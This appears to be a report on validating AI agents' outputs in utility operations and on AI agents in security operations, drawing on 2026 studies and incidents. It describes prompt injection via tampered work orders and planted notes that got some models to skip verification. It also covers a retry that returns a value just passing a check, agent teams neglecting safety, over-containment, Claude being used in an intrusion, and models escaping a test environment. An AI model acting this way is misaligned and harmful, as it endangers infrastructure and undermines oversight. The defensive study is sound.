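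Suppose past maintenance jobs took 40 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 6 hours. The standard deviation, often written as σ (sigma), measures how widely values spread around their average. Control limits usually lie three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 40 − 18 = 22 hours and 40 + 18 = 58 hours. If repair times follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of genuine jobs fall between these limits, so the check would wrongly flag about 3 good orders in 1,000. Real repair times often include a few very long jobs, which would raise that number.

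The check catches unusual values, so it can miss a wrong value that falls within the normal range. If the agent writes 400 hours instead of 40, the order fails the check. But if a job needs 25 hours and the agent writes 55, the order passes, and the company reserves a crew for 30 hours more than the job needs.

Limits of two standard deviations, at 28 and 52 hours, would catch the 55 but would also flag about one good order in 20. Separate limits for each type of job are a better solution. If bearing replacements average 25 hours with a standard deviation of 4, limits of three standard deviations are 13 and 37 hours, and 55 is well outside them. However, the company needs enough past jobs of each type to calculate these limits, and a small company may have replaced only five of these bearings.

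The past records also have to be accurate. If a clerk once typed 400 hours instead of 40 and the mistake remains among 99 normal jobs, the average rises to about 44 hours and the standard deviation to about 36. The upper limit is then about 153 hours, so a wrong estimate of 150 would pass. The agent's own mistakes can also distort the limits if the company adds its estimates to the records and recalculates every month, because the limits will gradually move towards whatever the agent tends to write.

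### What happens after a failed check

The simplest response to a failed check is to retry by sending the output back to the model with the reason it failed. This works well for format errors, because the model only has to express the same answer differently. Retrying is riskier when the value itself is wrong. If the software reports that 400 hours exceeds the limit of 58, the model may return 57, which passes the check but is no better supported than the first answer. The company could cap the number of retries and tell the model which field failed without revealing the limit.

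If the retry fails too, the company can fall back on a method that doesn't use the model. For AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend failsafes that return a process to traditional automation or manual work. They also advise operators to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems and to explain in their incident plans how to bypass the AI. An office can do the same. For example, if more than 5% of a day's work orders fail their checks, the agent could stop and the planner could return to the old order form until someone finds the cause.

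The third option is to escalate the order to a person. That person needs to see which check failed and what the records show, because people approve far too many bad requests when the prompt contains little information. The company must also decide what happens while the order waits. Delaying a routine bearing replacement by a day does little harm, but an order to shut off a burst main needs someone on call.

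### Why a second check may add nothing

A company that doesn't trust one check may add another. Suppose the water company has a consistency check and a reviewing model, and each misses 10% of wrong orders. Out of 1,000 wrong orders, the consistency check misses 100. If the reviewing model's misses are independent of the consistency check's, it will catch 90 of those 100, and the other 10 will get through, for a combined miss rate of 10% × 10% = 1%.

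But suppose the consistency check missed those 100 orders because the asset register was wrong, and the reviewing model relies on the same register. The reviewing model will then miss the same orders, and the combined miss rate will still be 10%.

Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A company can measure the overlap by putting known errors through both checks and counting how many both miss. The test has to include errors in the shared records, or it will make the checks look more independent than they are.

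### Testing an action on a model of the grid

Three experiments from 2026 measured how well output checks work on power grids. Grid operation is outside the business network, but it is a good setting for studying these checks because software can calculate what an action would do before anyone takes it.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a threat that can start with an ordinary office document. A tampered work order tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent's command has the right format and names a real line, but disconnecting that line shifts its power to other lines and may overload them, or it may cut off part of the grid from the rest.

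TwinGridShield accepts only four types of command: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers' power or do nothing. It checks each command's format and range, then applies the command to a digital model of the grid. If the model predicts an overloaded line, an isolated section or another violation, the software withholds the command and sends a person a list of the limits the command would break.

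Rafy tested this on a standard research network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. A program that chose actions at random, not a language model, stood in for the agent. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. It produced 421 unsafe commands, which Rafy put through different checks.

| Check | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
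|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format and range | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| Model of the grid | 0 |

The format and range check stopped no commands because all of them were well formed. The text filter checked for visible signs of prompt injection, so it missed disguised instructions and those hidden in a retrieved procedure. The grid model calculated only what the command would do and did not use the text. The calculation took less than half a millisecond in 95% of trials.

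Rafy acknowledges that the score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment used the same grid model to classify commands as unsafe and to select which ones to release, so the result shows only that the software follows its own rules. Rafy therefore ran another 1,000 trials in which the real grid differed from the model.

| Size of the error in the model's data | Unsafe commands released when demand was wrong | Unsafe commands released when lines had less capacity than the model assumed |
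|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The errors in demand did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in capacity all made the grid look stronger than it was. The exact rates would differ on a real grid, since Rafy assigned the line capacities for the experiment and the model leaves out voltage.

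Business records can have both kinds of error. If the water company's estimates of repair times are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a check on the crew's total hours for the month may still be about right. But if crews often take parts from the shelf without recording it, every error makes the stock look larger than it is, and a check against the stock database will approve jobs for which there is no part.

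### When the agent and the check share false data

Rafy suggests that operators could allow for such errors with a safety margin, for instance by assuming that every line can carry less than its official capacity. Xia tested safety margins against an attacker who falsifies the data, and they worked badly.

The experiment simulates a local distribution network with 26 solar plants. An agent asks to let some plants export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere more than 5% above its nominal value. Xia generated 1,654 requests that would bring the voltage close to this limit, so that the checks would have to make fine distinctions.

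The agent and the check both use an estimate of the grid's current state, which software calculates from the operator's sensors, demand forecasts and the solar plants' own reports. The attacker controls the plants' reports, which reach the operator through outside cloud services. Small changes to these reports are enough to lower the estimated voltage. The results of standard tests for bad data hardly change, because the operator has few other measurements to check the reports against.

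Suppose the true voltage is 4.6% above nominal and the extra power would add 0.8 percentage points, raising it to an unsafe 5.4%. The false reports have lowered the estimate to 3.9%, so the agent calculates a result of 4.7% and proposes the change. The check starts from the same estimate, also gets 4.7% and approves the change. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they rely on the same false estimate, so their agreement is no evidence that the change is safe.

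A check that combined a grid model with bad-data tests would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in this part of the experiment if there had been no attack, but it approved 95% of them under attack. Xia compared this check with several alternatives.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
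| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar plants for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing the estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculating from independent meters, plus a trial step | 3% | 22% |

An attacker who knows the margin can falsify the data a little more. Requesting the data from the plants again doesn't help, because the attacker sends the same false values.

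The most effective check reads up to four smart meters that the attacker can't alter. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's voltage reading and rejects the request if any total is over the limit. In the example, a meter would read about 4.6% and the total would be 5.4%, so the check would reject the request. The trial step applies a quarter or half of the requested increase and tests whether the voltage rises as predicted.

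An independent meter reading helps most when it can overrule the shared data. When the software only checked whether the meters agreed with the estimate, the attacker could keep the difference small enough to pass as ordinary meter error. Another version fed the meter readings into the estimate with the other data, but the false reports outweighed the four true readings. This version approved 32% of unsafe requests, while a version that recalculated directly from the meters approved 8%, with both set to reject similar numbers of safe requests.

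The method rejected 22% of safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the limit. Xia expects almost no false rejections further from the limit. Reading the meters takes minutes, so the method would not work for decisions that have to be made faster.

The attacker did better after studying the check, getting 87% of unsafe requests through. The software predicted the voltage rise from the plants' own reports of their current output. A plant that falsely reported being near full output seemed to have little power left to add, so the predicted rise was far too small. Xia then based the prediction on the export limits set by the operator instead, but attacks designed for this improved check still got 20% of unsafe requests through.

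A clerical error was also hard to catch. These power lines have three conductors, called phases, and in some tests the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase. In those cases, the grid model with bad-data tests approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the best independent check approved 12%. The meters gave true voltages but were only partly independent, because the same records showed which phase each meter was on.

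Xia also replaced the agent with language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5), which did better than Xia had predicted. With no check in place, they chose to read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack caused a violation. When Xia added a note to the data stating that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one. The independent check, applied to the same decisions, blocked all three.

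In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could use the independent check as a tool, and did so in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly passed. A compulsory check protects against an agent that skips it, but operators also have to improve the check itself.

### Keeping the model from writing numbers

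Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a system that works more like an office assistant, answering questions from the staff of a transmission operator, which runs a high-voltage grid. The system combines a simulation of the Greek transmission network with historical measurements. When someone asks for a day's peak demand, the language model selects one of nine tools and fills in the date, and ordinary software does the calculation.

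A layer of fixed code between the model and the tools enforces four rules. The model can use only approved tools and can take only a limited number of steps, normally five. Actions with side effects need a person's approval. The model cannot write any numbers in its answers.

Suppose a tool finds that demand peaked at 8,200 megawatts at 8 p.m. The software labels this fact F1, and the model writes a sentence containing the label. The software then replaces the label with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the tool's results. If more than half of the expected measurements are missing, the software reports the gap and gives no answer.

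The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including 14 with attacks such as planted instructions and corrupted measurements. They ran every task three times on each of four models, 1,416 runs in total, and found no violation of the rules. Because fixed code enforces the rules, this mainly shows that the code withstood the attacks the researchers tried, and it does not show whether the answers were right. In a separate set of 590 runs with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, the system completed 93.7% of tasks.

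Without the layer, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and the tools' results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. Removing the layer took away several protections at once, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the number check. When Mylonas and colleagues removed only the number check and the step that summarises results for the model, the tools' results still supported the numbers in 93.2% of answers to numerical tasks. With the format and range check turned off, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through.

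The most useful result for an office is that 11 of 310 routine runs produced wrong answers that passed the number check. In these runs, the model chose the wrong source or settings. For example, it answered a question about wind power from the solar column and retrieved data for a neighbouring day. Every number was genuine, but it was the answer to a different question. Each answer displayed its source and settings, so a careful reader could have noticed the error. The researchers plan to test whether operators notice such errors.

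They also propose a list of easily confused sources, which would make the software prompt the user to clarify before it retrieves anything. The water company could list pumps with similar names. The extra delay would be small, since the whole layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to answers that typically took about two seconds.

### Using these checks on a work order

The labels for numbers would be easy to adopt in a business network. The agent could write the text of a work order while ordinary software inserted the part number, the valve and the date from the company's records. This would prevent the agent from inventing a valve, but it could still choose the record for the wrong pump, so the order should show the pump's name and location where the crew will see them.

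Simulation is harder to transfer to office work, most of which has no equivalent of the equations that describe a power grid. For example, no formula can determine whether a customer deserves a refund. But some office decisions have effects that software can calculate. Suppose a work order to replace a bearing will take pump 3 out of service for 12 hours. The reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres, must not fall below 2,000, and loses 200 an hour while the pump is off. The order passes the check because the reservoir can go 20 hours without the pump.

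This check has the same weakness Xia found in the grid model. The agent and the simulation both take the reservoir's level from the copy of the historian in the buffer zone. If the copy stopped updating on Tuesday and the reservoir now holds only 4,000 cubic metres, it will reach its minimum after 10 hours, two hours before the pump is back.

A call to the control room, where staff can see the live level, would provide independent evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly suggest training OT staff to validate AI outputs with other sensors or their own senses. For a spare part, the evidence could be a photograph of the label on the old bearing. The software should then use the new information instead of the old record. If it only checks whether the two are roughly similar, it can miss a small but important difference, as happened in the comparison with independent meters.

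The company's rules, rather than the agent, should also determine which facts to confirm. In the runs with the planted note, Sonnet read twelve meters before its one unsafe approval, all of them at the solar plants rather than where the grid model predicted the largest rise. An agent's log can look thorough even if the agent confirmed the crew, the date and the part but not the water level.

Independent evidence takes staff time, so a company can't collect it for every order. Xia suggests collecting it only for requests that the model places near a limit. But false data can make a dangerous request look well within limits, as the old reading did for the reservoir. The company could also spot-check random orders that seem to have plenty of margin, and set an alarm for when the copied historian stops updating.

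### Asking a second model to review the work

Many office outputs are free text, which fixed rules can't check well, so a company may have a second language model review what the agent has written. The reviewing model can detect that a technician's note contradicts the work order even if nobody wrote a rule for it. But it usually reads the same documents as the agent, so an incorrect register or a hidden instruction can mislead both. If the company uses the same model for both jobs, the agent and the reviewer will probably also miss many of the same errors.

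Models also tend to guess when they don't know something. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of this called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open-answer questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

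A low rate doesn't by itself make a model a good reviewer. On a list from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A model can get a very low rate by declining almost every difficult question, and a reviewer that did so would send most orders back to the planner. The test also measures what models recall from memory, so it doesn't predict how often a reviewer with the maintenance manual would be wrong. It does suggest that the reviewer may well guess if the relevant page is missing.

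Adding more reviewers may not help much either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

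Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A utility therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

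The researchers tried assigning a separate reviewer to each programmer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

The main reason for the gap in the sepsis task appears to be that no agent took responsibility for the finished program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and attempting repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure depends on another language model's analysis of the transcripts, and the explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

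Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and one programmer took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. This brought teams close to the single agents in most cases, although teams using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured how agents trade safety against cost, not how often a reviewer catches a wrong part number.

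Still, the water company's agents face a similar conflict when a manager wants repairs to be both quick and safe. The company could give a reviewing agent a written list of bounds and make it responsible for the whole work order, including how the parts, valves and timing fit together. In the experiment, the responsible agent could change any file, which would go against least privilege in a business network. The company could instead let its reviewer block an order and send it to the planner, but the researchers did not test whether an agent with only those powers would do as well.

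## AI agents that defend the network

Checking an AI agent's output takes time. There is usually enough time to check a work order, but a company under attack may have much less, especially if the attacker also uses AI.

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the business network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run most of the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data. While surveying the business network, Claude found a server that links office systems to the plant and marked it as a valuable target, although the attacker had not previously shown interest in operational technology (OT). Automated attempts to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

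Dragos, which specialises in OT security, found nothing new in the attacker's techniques, but the attack was unusually fast. Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the business network, and the attacker produced tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks to write. Dragos concludes that operators can't rely on prevention alone and also need to detect intruders and respond to them. The company sells detection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and in Monterrey the last preventive measure, a password, stopped the attacker from getting further. But the attacker was already inside the business network by then, and a weaker password would have left the utility little time to react.

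On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which a language model automates stages of an attack. The victims included critical infrastructure organisations, but CISA didn't say how many. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, CISA found that the frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks. They let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes.

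The FBI found that some intrusions using a framework called ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Defenders often take longer than that to decide how to respond. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". A defending agent could make that decision faster, but it could also take the wrong system offline.

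### From an alert to a disconnected machine

Suppose that at 3 a.m. someone logs in to a purchasing clerk's account at the water company from another country, and detection software raises an alert. In a human team, a junior analyst would triage the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or escalate it. More experienced analysts then take over the harder cases, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025). An agent could do the triage by checking whether the clerk is travelling and whether the account has logged in from that country before.

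If the login still looks suspicious, the agent investigates by searching the logs for the files the account opened and for other accounts that used the same address. To contain the threat, the agent might then disable the account or isolate the clerk's laptop by cutting it off from everything except the security team's tools. Finally, the team or the agent restores the affected machines.

| Step | Example | What a mistake can cost |
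|---|---|---|
| Triage | Escalate the alert or close it | A few minutes of an analyst's time, or a missed attack |
| Investigation | Trace what the account did | Staff act on a false account of the attack |
| Containment of one user | Disable the clerk's account | The clerk can't order parts until someone restores it |
| Containment of a shared system | Isolate the billing server | A whole department stops work |
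| Recovery | Rebuild a server from a backup | Work saved since the backup disappears |

The direct damage from a mistake grows at each step, because the later steps change more systems and are harder to undo. But mistakes in triage can also do harm, even though the agent only reads and classifies alerts. If the agent closes a real alert, nobody may look at it again.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that security teams already run playbooks that isolate or rebuild a machine without a person's approval when a known attack signature appears. An agent could do the same for attacks that have no signature, but the evidence in those cases is usually less clear.

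### A thousand false alarms a day

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in checks on work orders, because attacks are much rarer than bad orders. Suppose the water company's systems record a million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and the detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it will flag 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001), so the chance that a flagged event is malicious is about 1% (9.9 ÷ 1,009.9).

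Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change this result. For half of the flagged events to be real attacks, the company would have to reduce false alarms a hundredfold, to 0.001% of harmless events.

An agent that automatically isolates the machine or disables the account behind every flagged event could cut off hundreds of healthy machines in a day, even though several alerts may concern the same machine.

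An engineer from the supplier of the control-room software might connect at 2 a.m. to repair an alarm server, run administrator commands and copy files onto the machine. An intruder would do much the same. If the agent disables the engineer's account halfway through the repair, the alarm server may stay down until someone confirms who the engineer is and restores the account. Control-room staff would then have to watch the pumps without those alarms or send crews to check the pumps.

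A defensive agent may well isolate the billing system by mistake too. At the end of the month, the billing system reads every customer's record and sends a large file to the bank, which can look like data theft. Isolating it would stop payments. It could also lead staff to believe that an attack was under way and halt the service as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline's staff did.

An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. If the agent disables any account after several failed logins, someone who knows the control-room supplier's username can lock the supplier out by typing wrong passwords.

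### How well agents triage alerts

A company could have an agent investigate the thousand false alarms before anything is cut off. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured how well this works in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded activity from an office network through a standard monitoring system and selected 1,247 of the alerts it produced, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, an agent running on GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating it.

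Each of the five common designs tested missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which runs up to three searches and then decides, did best overall. A design that wrote and answered its own checking questions used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

Many of the mistakes followed a search that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. At the water company, an agent might search for the clerk's account in the wrong hour, find nothing and close the alert, even though the evidence was in the records from another hour.

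Agents made more errors when asked to review their own decisions. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The agent usually reinterpreted the records it already had instead of looking for new ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent investigates and commits to a proposed decision. Another agent challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge either makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%) and raised false alarms on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

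If AIDA did as well at the water company, about 12 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain, along with 9.6 real ones, so an escalated alert would have about a 45% chance of being real. This would greatly help an analyst working through a queue, but an agent that isolated machines in response to each escalated alert would still be wrong more often than right.

AIDA would probably do worse in practice, because Tsegai and colleagues designed it after studying the other agents' mistakes on the same alerts. The attack was also unusually easy to distinguish from harmless activity. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but the test therefore included few of the ambiguous cases that make triage difficult. Only two alerts came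 from the stage a utility would most want to catch, in which the attacker gained greater privileges on a machine.

### An assistant in a university's security centre

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study in which 45 security analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. Just over half of the queries were about understanding commands or writing and editing text. The analysts mainly used the model to make sense of what they were seeing and kept the important decisions for themselves.

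Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, put an agent into the daily work of a university's security centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study and built the agent, which gathers evidence and drafts a report on each alert. It runs on the centre's own hardware and can read records but can't change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets in the final months, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

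The analysts accepted the agent's evidence more often than its conclusions. They reused at least some of its text on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it proposed and recommended doing nothing, in two cases because someone had already acted. They never added an action or substituted a stronger one. If the agent had carried out its own recommendations, on about 30% of the tickets it would have taken an action that the analyst considered unnecessary.

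Many of the disagreements arose because analysts knew things that weren't in any log. The agent was unsure about 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Of those 26, 15 involved a tunnel, a private connection that lets outsiders reach a computer through a firewall. A tunnel would be suspicious on most business networks, but students at this university often set them up. Banstola and colleagues write that the deciding fact was a base rate that "lives in the analyst's head". In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a practitioner who had tried triage with a language model similarly found it too generic for customers' unusual systems. The water company's agent would need to be told, for example, that the control-room supplier often works at night.

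The agent also made plain errors. On one ticket, it reported malware that was mentioned only in the alert's background reading. On another, it invented a web address, which an analyst caught by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts hardly used the agent until the researchers added screenshots of the original pages it had consulted. Software captures the screenshots, so the language model can't make them up, and analysts can check them at a glance. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on almost half of the centre's tickets.

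Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its main users 30% to 50% of their time. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody timed the same analysts without the agent, and one analyst typically took much longer with it than they had estimated for a routine ticket. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and no independent expert checked who was right when they disagreed with it. The study shows more about how analysts divide the work with an agent than about how accurate the agent is.

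### Agents that contain the wrong machine

Researchers have tested agents that are allowed to contain attacks, but only in simulations. *OpenSec* (2026) gave several models 40 simulated incidents each, in which some of the evidence was adversarial, and let them take containment actions.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Containments preceded by a check of trusted evidence about the target |
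|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat. They also cut off things unrelated to it. The instructions may have encouraged this by listing every containment tool with usage examples. All three models are about a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, given the low figures in the last column, a simple safeguard would be for ordinary code to refuse any containment until the agent has retrieved trusted evidence about that particular machine.

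These agents did too much, whereas the ones that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed too many real alerts. The models, instructions and data all differed, so a company can't assume which mistake its own agent will tend to make and has to measure both.

A team of agents can also identify the compromised machine but cut off a healthy one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which one of two remote-access gateways was compromised and the agent in charge contained the other. An analyst agent identified the compromised gateway and objected, but the agent in charge refused to change the target. Even the analyst agent's final record listed the healthy gateway as the contained machine. This single case doesn't show how common the error is, but it illustrates why a containment program should compare its target with the investigation's findings before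 it acts.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm to users more directly. It used CAGE 4, a simulated network in which five defending agents face an attacker while simulated employees try to work. The defenders lose points when employees can't use a system, whether the attacker has disrupted it or a defender has taken it offline for repair.

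A team of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 points, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many practice rounds which actions score best. The language models were also about 104 times slower. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, their score was worse than with no defenders. A model sometimes misread which agent had sent a warning.

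Castro and colleagues ran only two rounds per experiment, and the comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models how the scoring worked, whereas the trained agents had practised on it. The models also had no option to wait. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any order sent to an agent still busy with its last one, so some of the language models' orders probably had no effect.

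Rice and colleagues also found problems with the score. The simulator deducts a point for every order to rebuild a machine, a penalty missing from the official scoring tables. This penalty accounted for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, a leading trained defender. KEEP lost about six times as many points against an attacker that concentrated on disruption. A CAGE 4 score is therefore weak evidence of how a defender would do on a real network. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that responds to attacks in production.

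The more recent *Ask the Expert* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. A language model suggests responses for each machine, and a reinforcement-learning program earns extra points in training for following them. The reinforcement-learning program is faster and chooses the actions, so the defence doesn't have to wait for a language model at every step. The tests again use simulated networks, with 13 machines.

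### How a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers

Defensive software can do serious damage without a language model. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon's detection rules crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, including some that airlines and hospitals depended on. CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from the AI in its product.

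CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a type of rule the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program that ran the rules received only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it.

One of the rules in the July update required a specific value in the 21st input. When the program tried to read that input, it went past the end of its list into memory it shouldn't have accessed, and crashed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

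CrowdStrike's validator checked new rules against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and approved them. The validator and the rule both relied on the false assumption that there would be 21 inputs, much as an agent and a grid model can both rely on the same false voltage reading. A bounds check, a line of code that confirms the 21st input exists before reading it, would have prevented the crash regardless of the definition. The tests missed the problem because they also accepted any value for that input.

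The company also sent the update out without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets a change first. It released a corrected file 78 minutes later, but computers that kept crashing at startup couldn't receive it, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the affected type of installation was back online. CrowdStrike has since added the bounds check, corrected the validator, introduced staged rollouts and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

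An agent that can write detection rules or block connections across a whole company could cause a similar failure. The water company could apply the agent's changes first to a few office computers, then to the rest of the office, and only later to the machines that the control room depends on. It would also need a way to undo the changes on a disconnected machine, because an agent that cuts a server off from the network may no longer be able to reach it.

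But a staged rollout gives an intruder more time during an attack. The company could therefore roll out new rules in stages but allow faster action on individual machines, where a mistake can't spread.

### Which responses can go ahead without approval

John Harmon, an executive at Elastic, told MeriTalk that defenders "can't answer machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes". Elastic sells security software, but the argument has some merit. If an intruder uses a stolen password after eight minutes, an engineer who needs ten minutes to wake up and read the alert can't prevent it.

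In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The advice followed an OpenAI test in which models with some safeguards deliberately turned off got out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agency called defensive agents a potential "force multiplier". It recommended starting with low-risk tasks, making sure staff can reverse an agent's actions, and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

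The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests that AI could run many playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents while people oversee the high-impact decisions. Any action taken without approval at the time should be narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Harmon also wants people to keep the critical decisions, so the two positions differ mainly on which actions count as critical.

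A company can work this out by comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss from leaving a real intruder alone until a person responds, and *C* the cost of cutting off a healthy system. Acting immediately is worthwhile on average if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). The water company might estimate the following costs for an hour's delay.

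| Action | Cost if the alert is false (*C*) | Loss if the company waits (*L*) | Act at once if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a clerk's laptop | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |
| Isolate the billing server | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |
| Disable the control-room supplier's account during a repair | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% |

If a raw alert has a 1% chance of being real, the agent should take none of these actions automatically. After triage as good as AIDA's, the chance would be about 45%. The agent could then isolate the laptop, but should leave the decision about the supplier's account to a person. For the billing server, a slightly different estimate of the costs would reverse the decision.

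The formula treats each action separately, which is a serious limitation. Isolating one laptop causes little disruption, but isolating every laptop in the office would stop the company's work. The company should therefore cap how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour, and have the agent call someone when it reaches the cap. The formula also assumes that the person who takes over will make a better decision. They may not, because tired reviewers approve most of the bad requests they see.

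The loss from waiting depends on how long the company takes to respond, and the company can shorten that time without AI. CISA recommends naming in advance the people authorised to contain an attack. If the engineer on call can isolate the billing server without first finding a manager, an hour's delay might become ten minutes, and fewer actions would need to be automatic.

Faster containment also does little good if nobody notices the attack. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to test their defences with simulated attacks. At the first, the testers took over several workstations and gained wider privileges without the security operations centre flagging them. The other organisation's centre caught and isolated the first intrusion. An agent that isolates machines within seconds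 of an alert would have helped the first organisation little, because it did not notice the attack.

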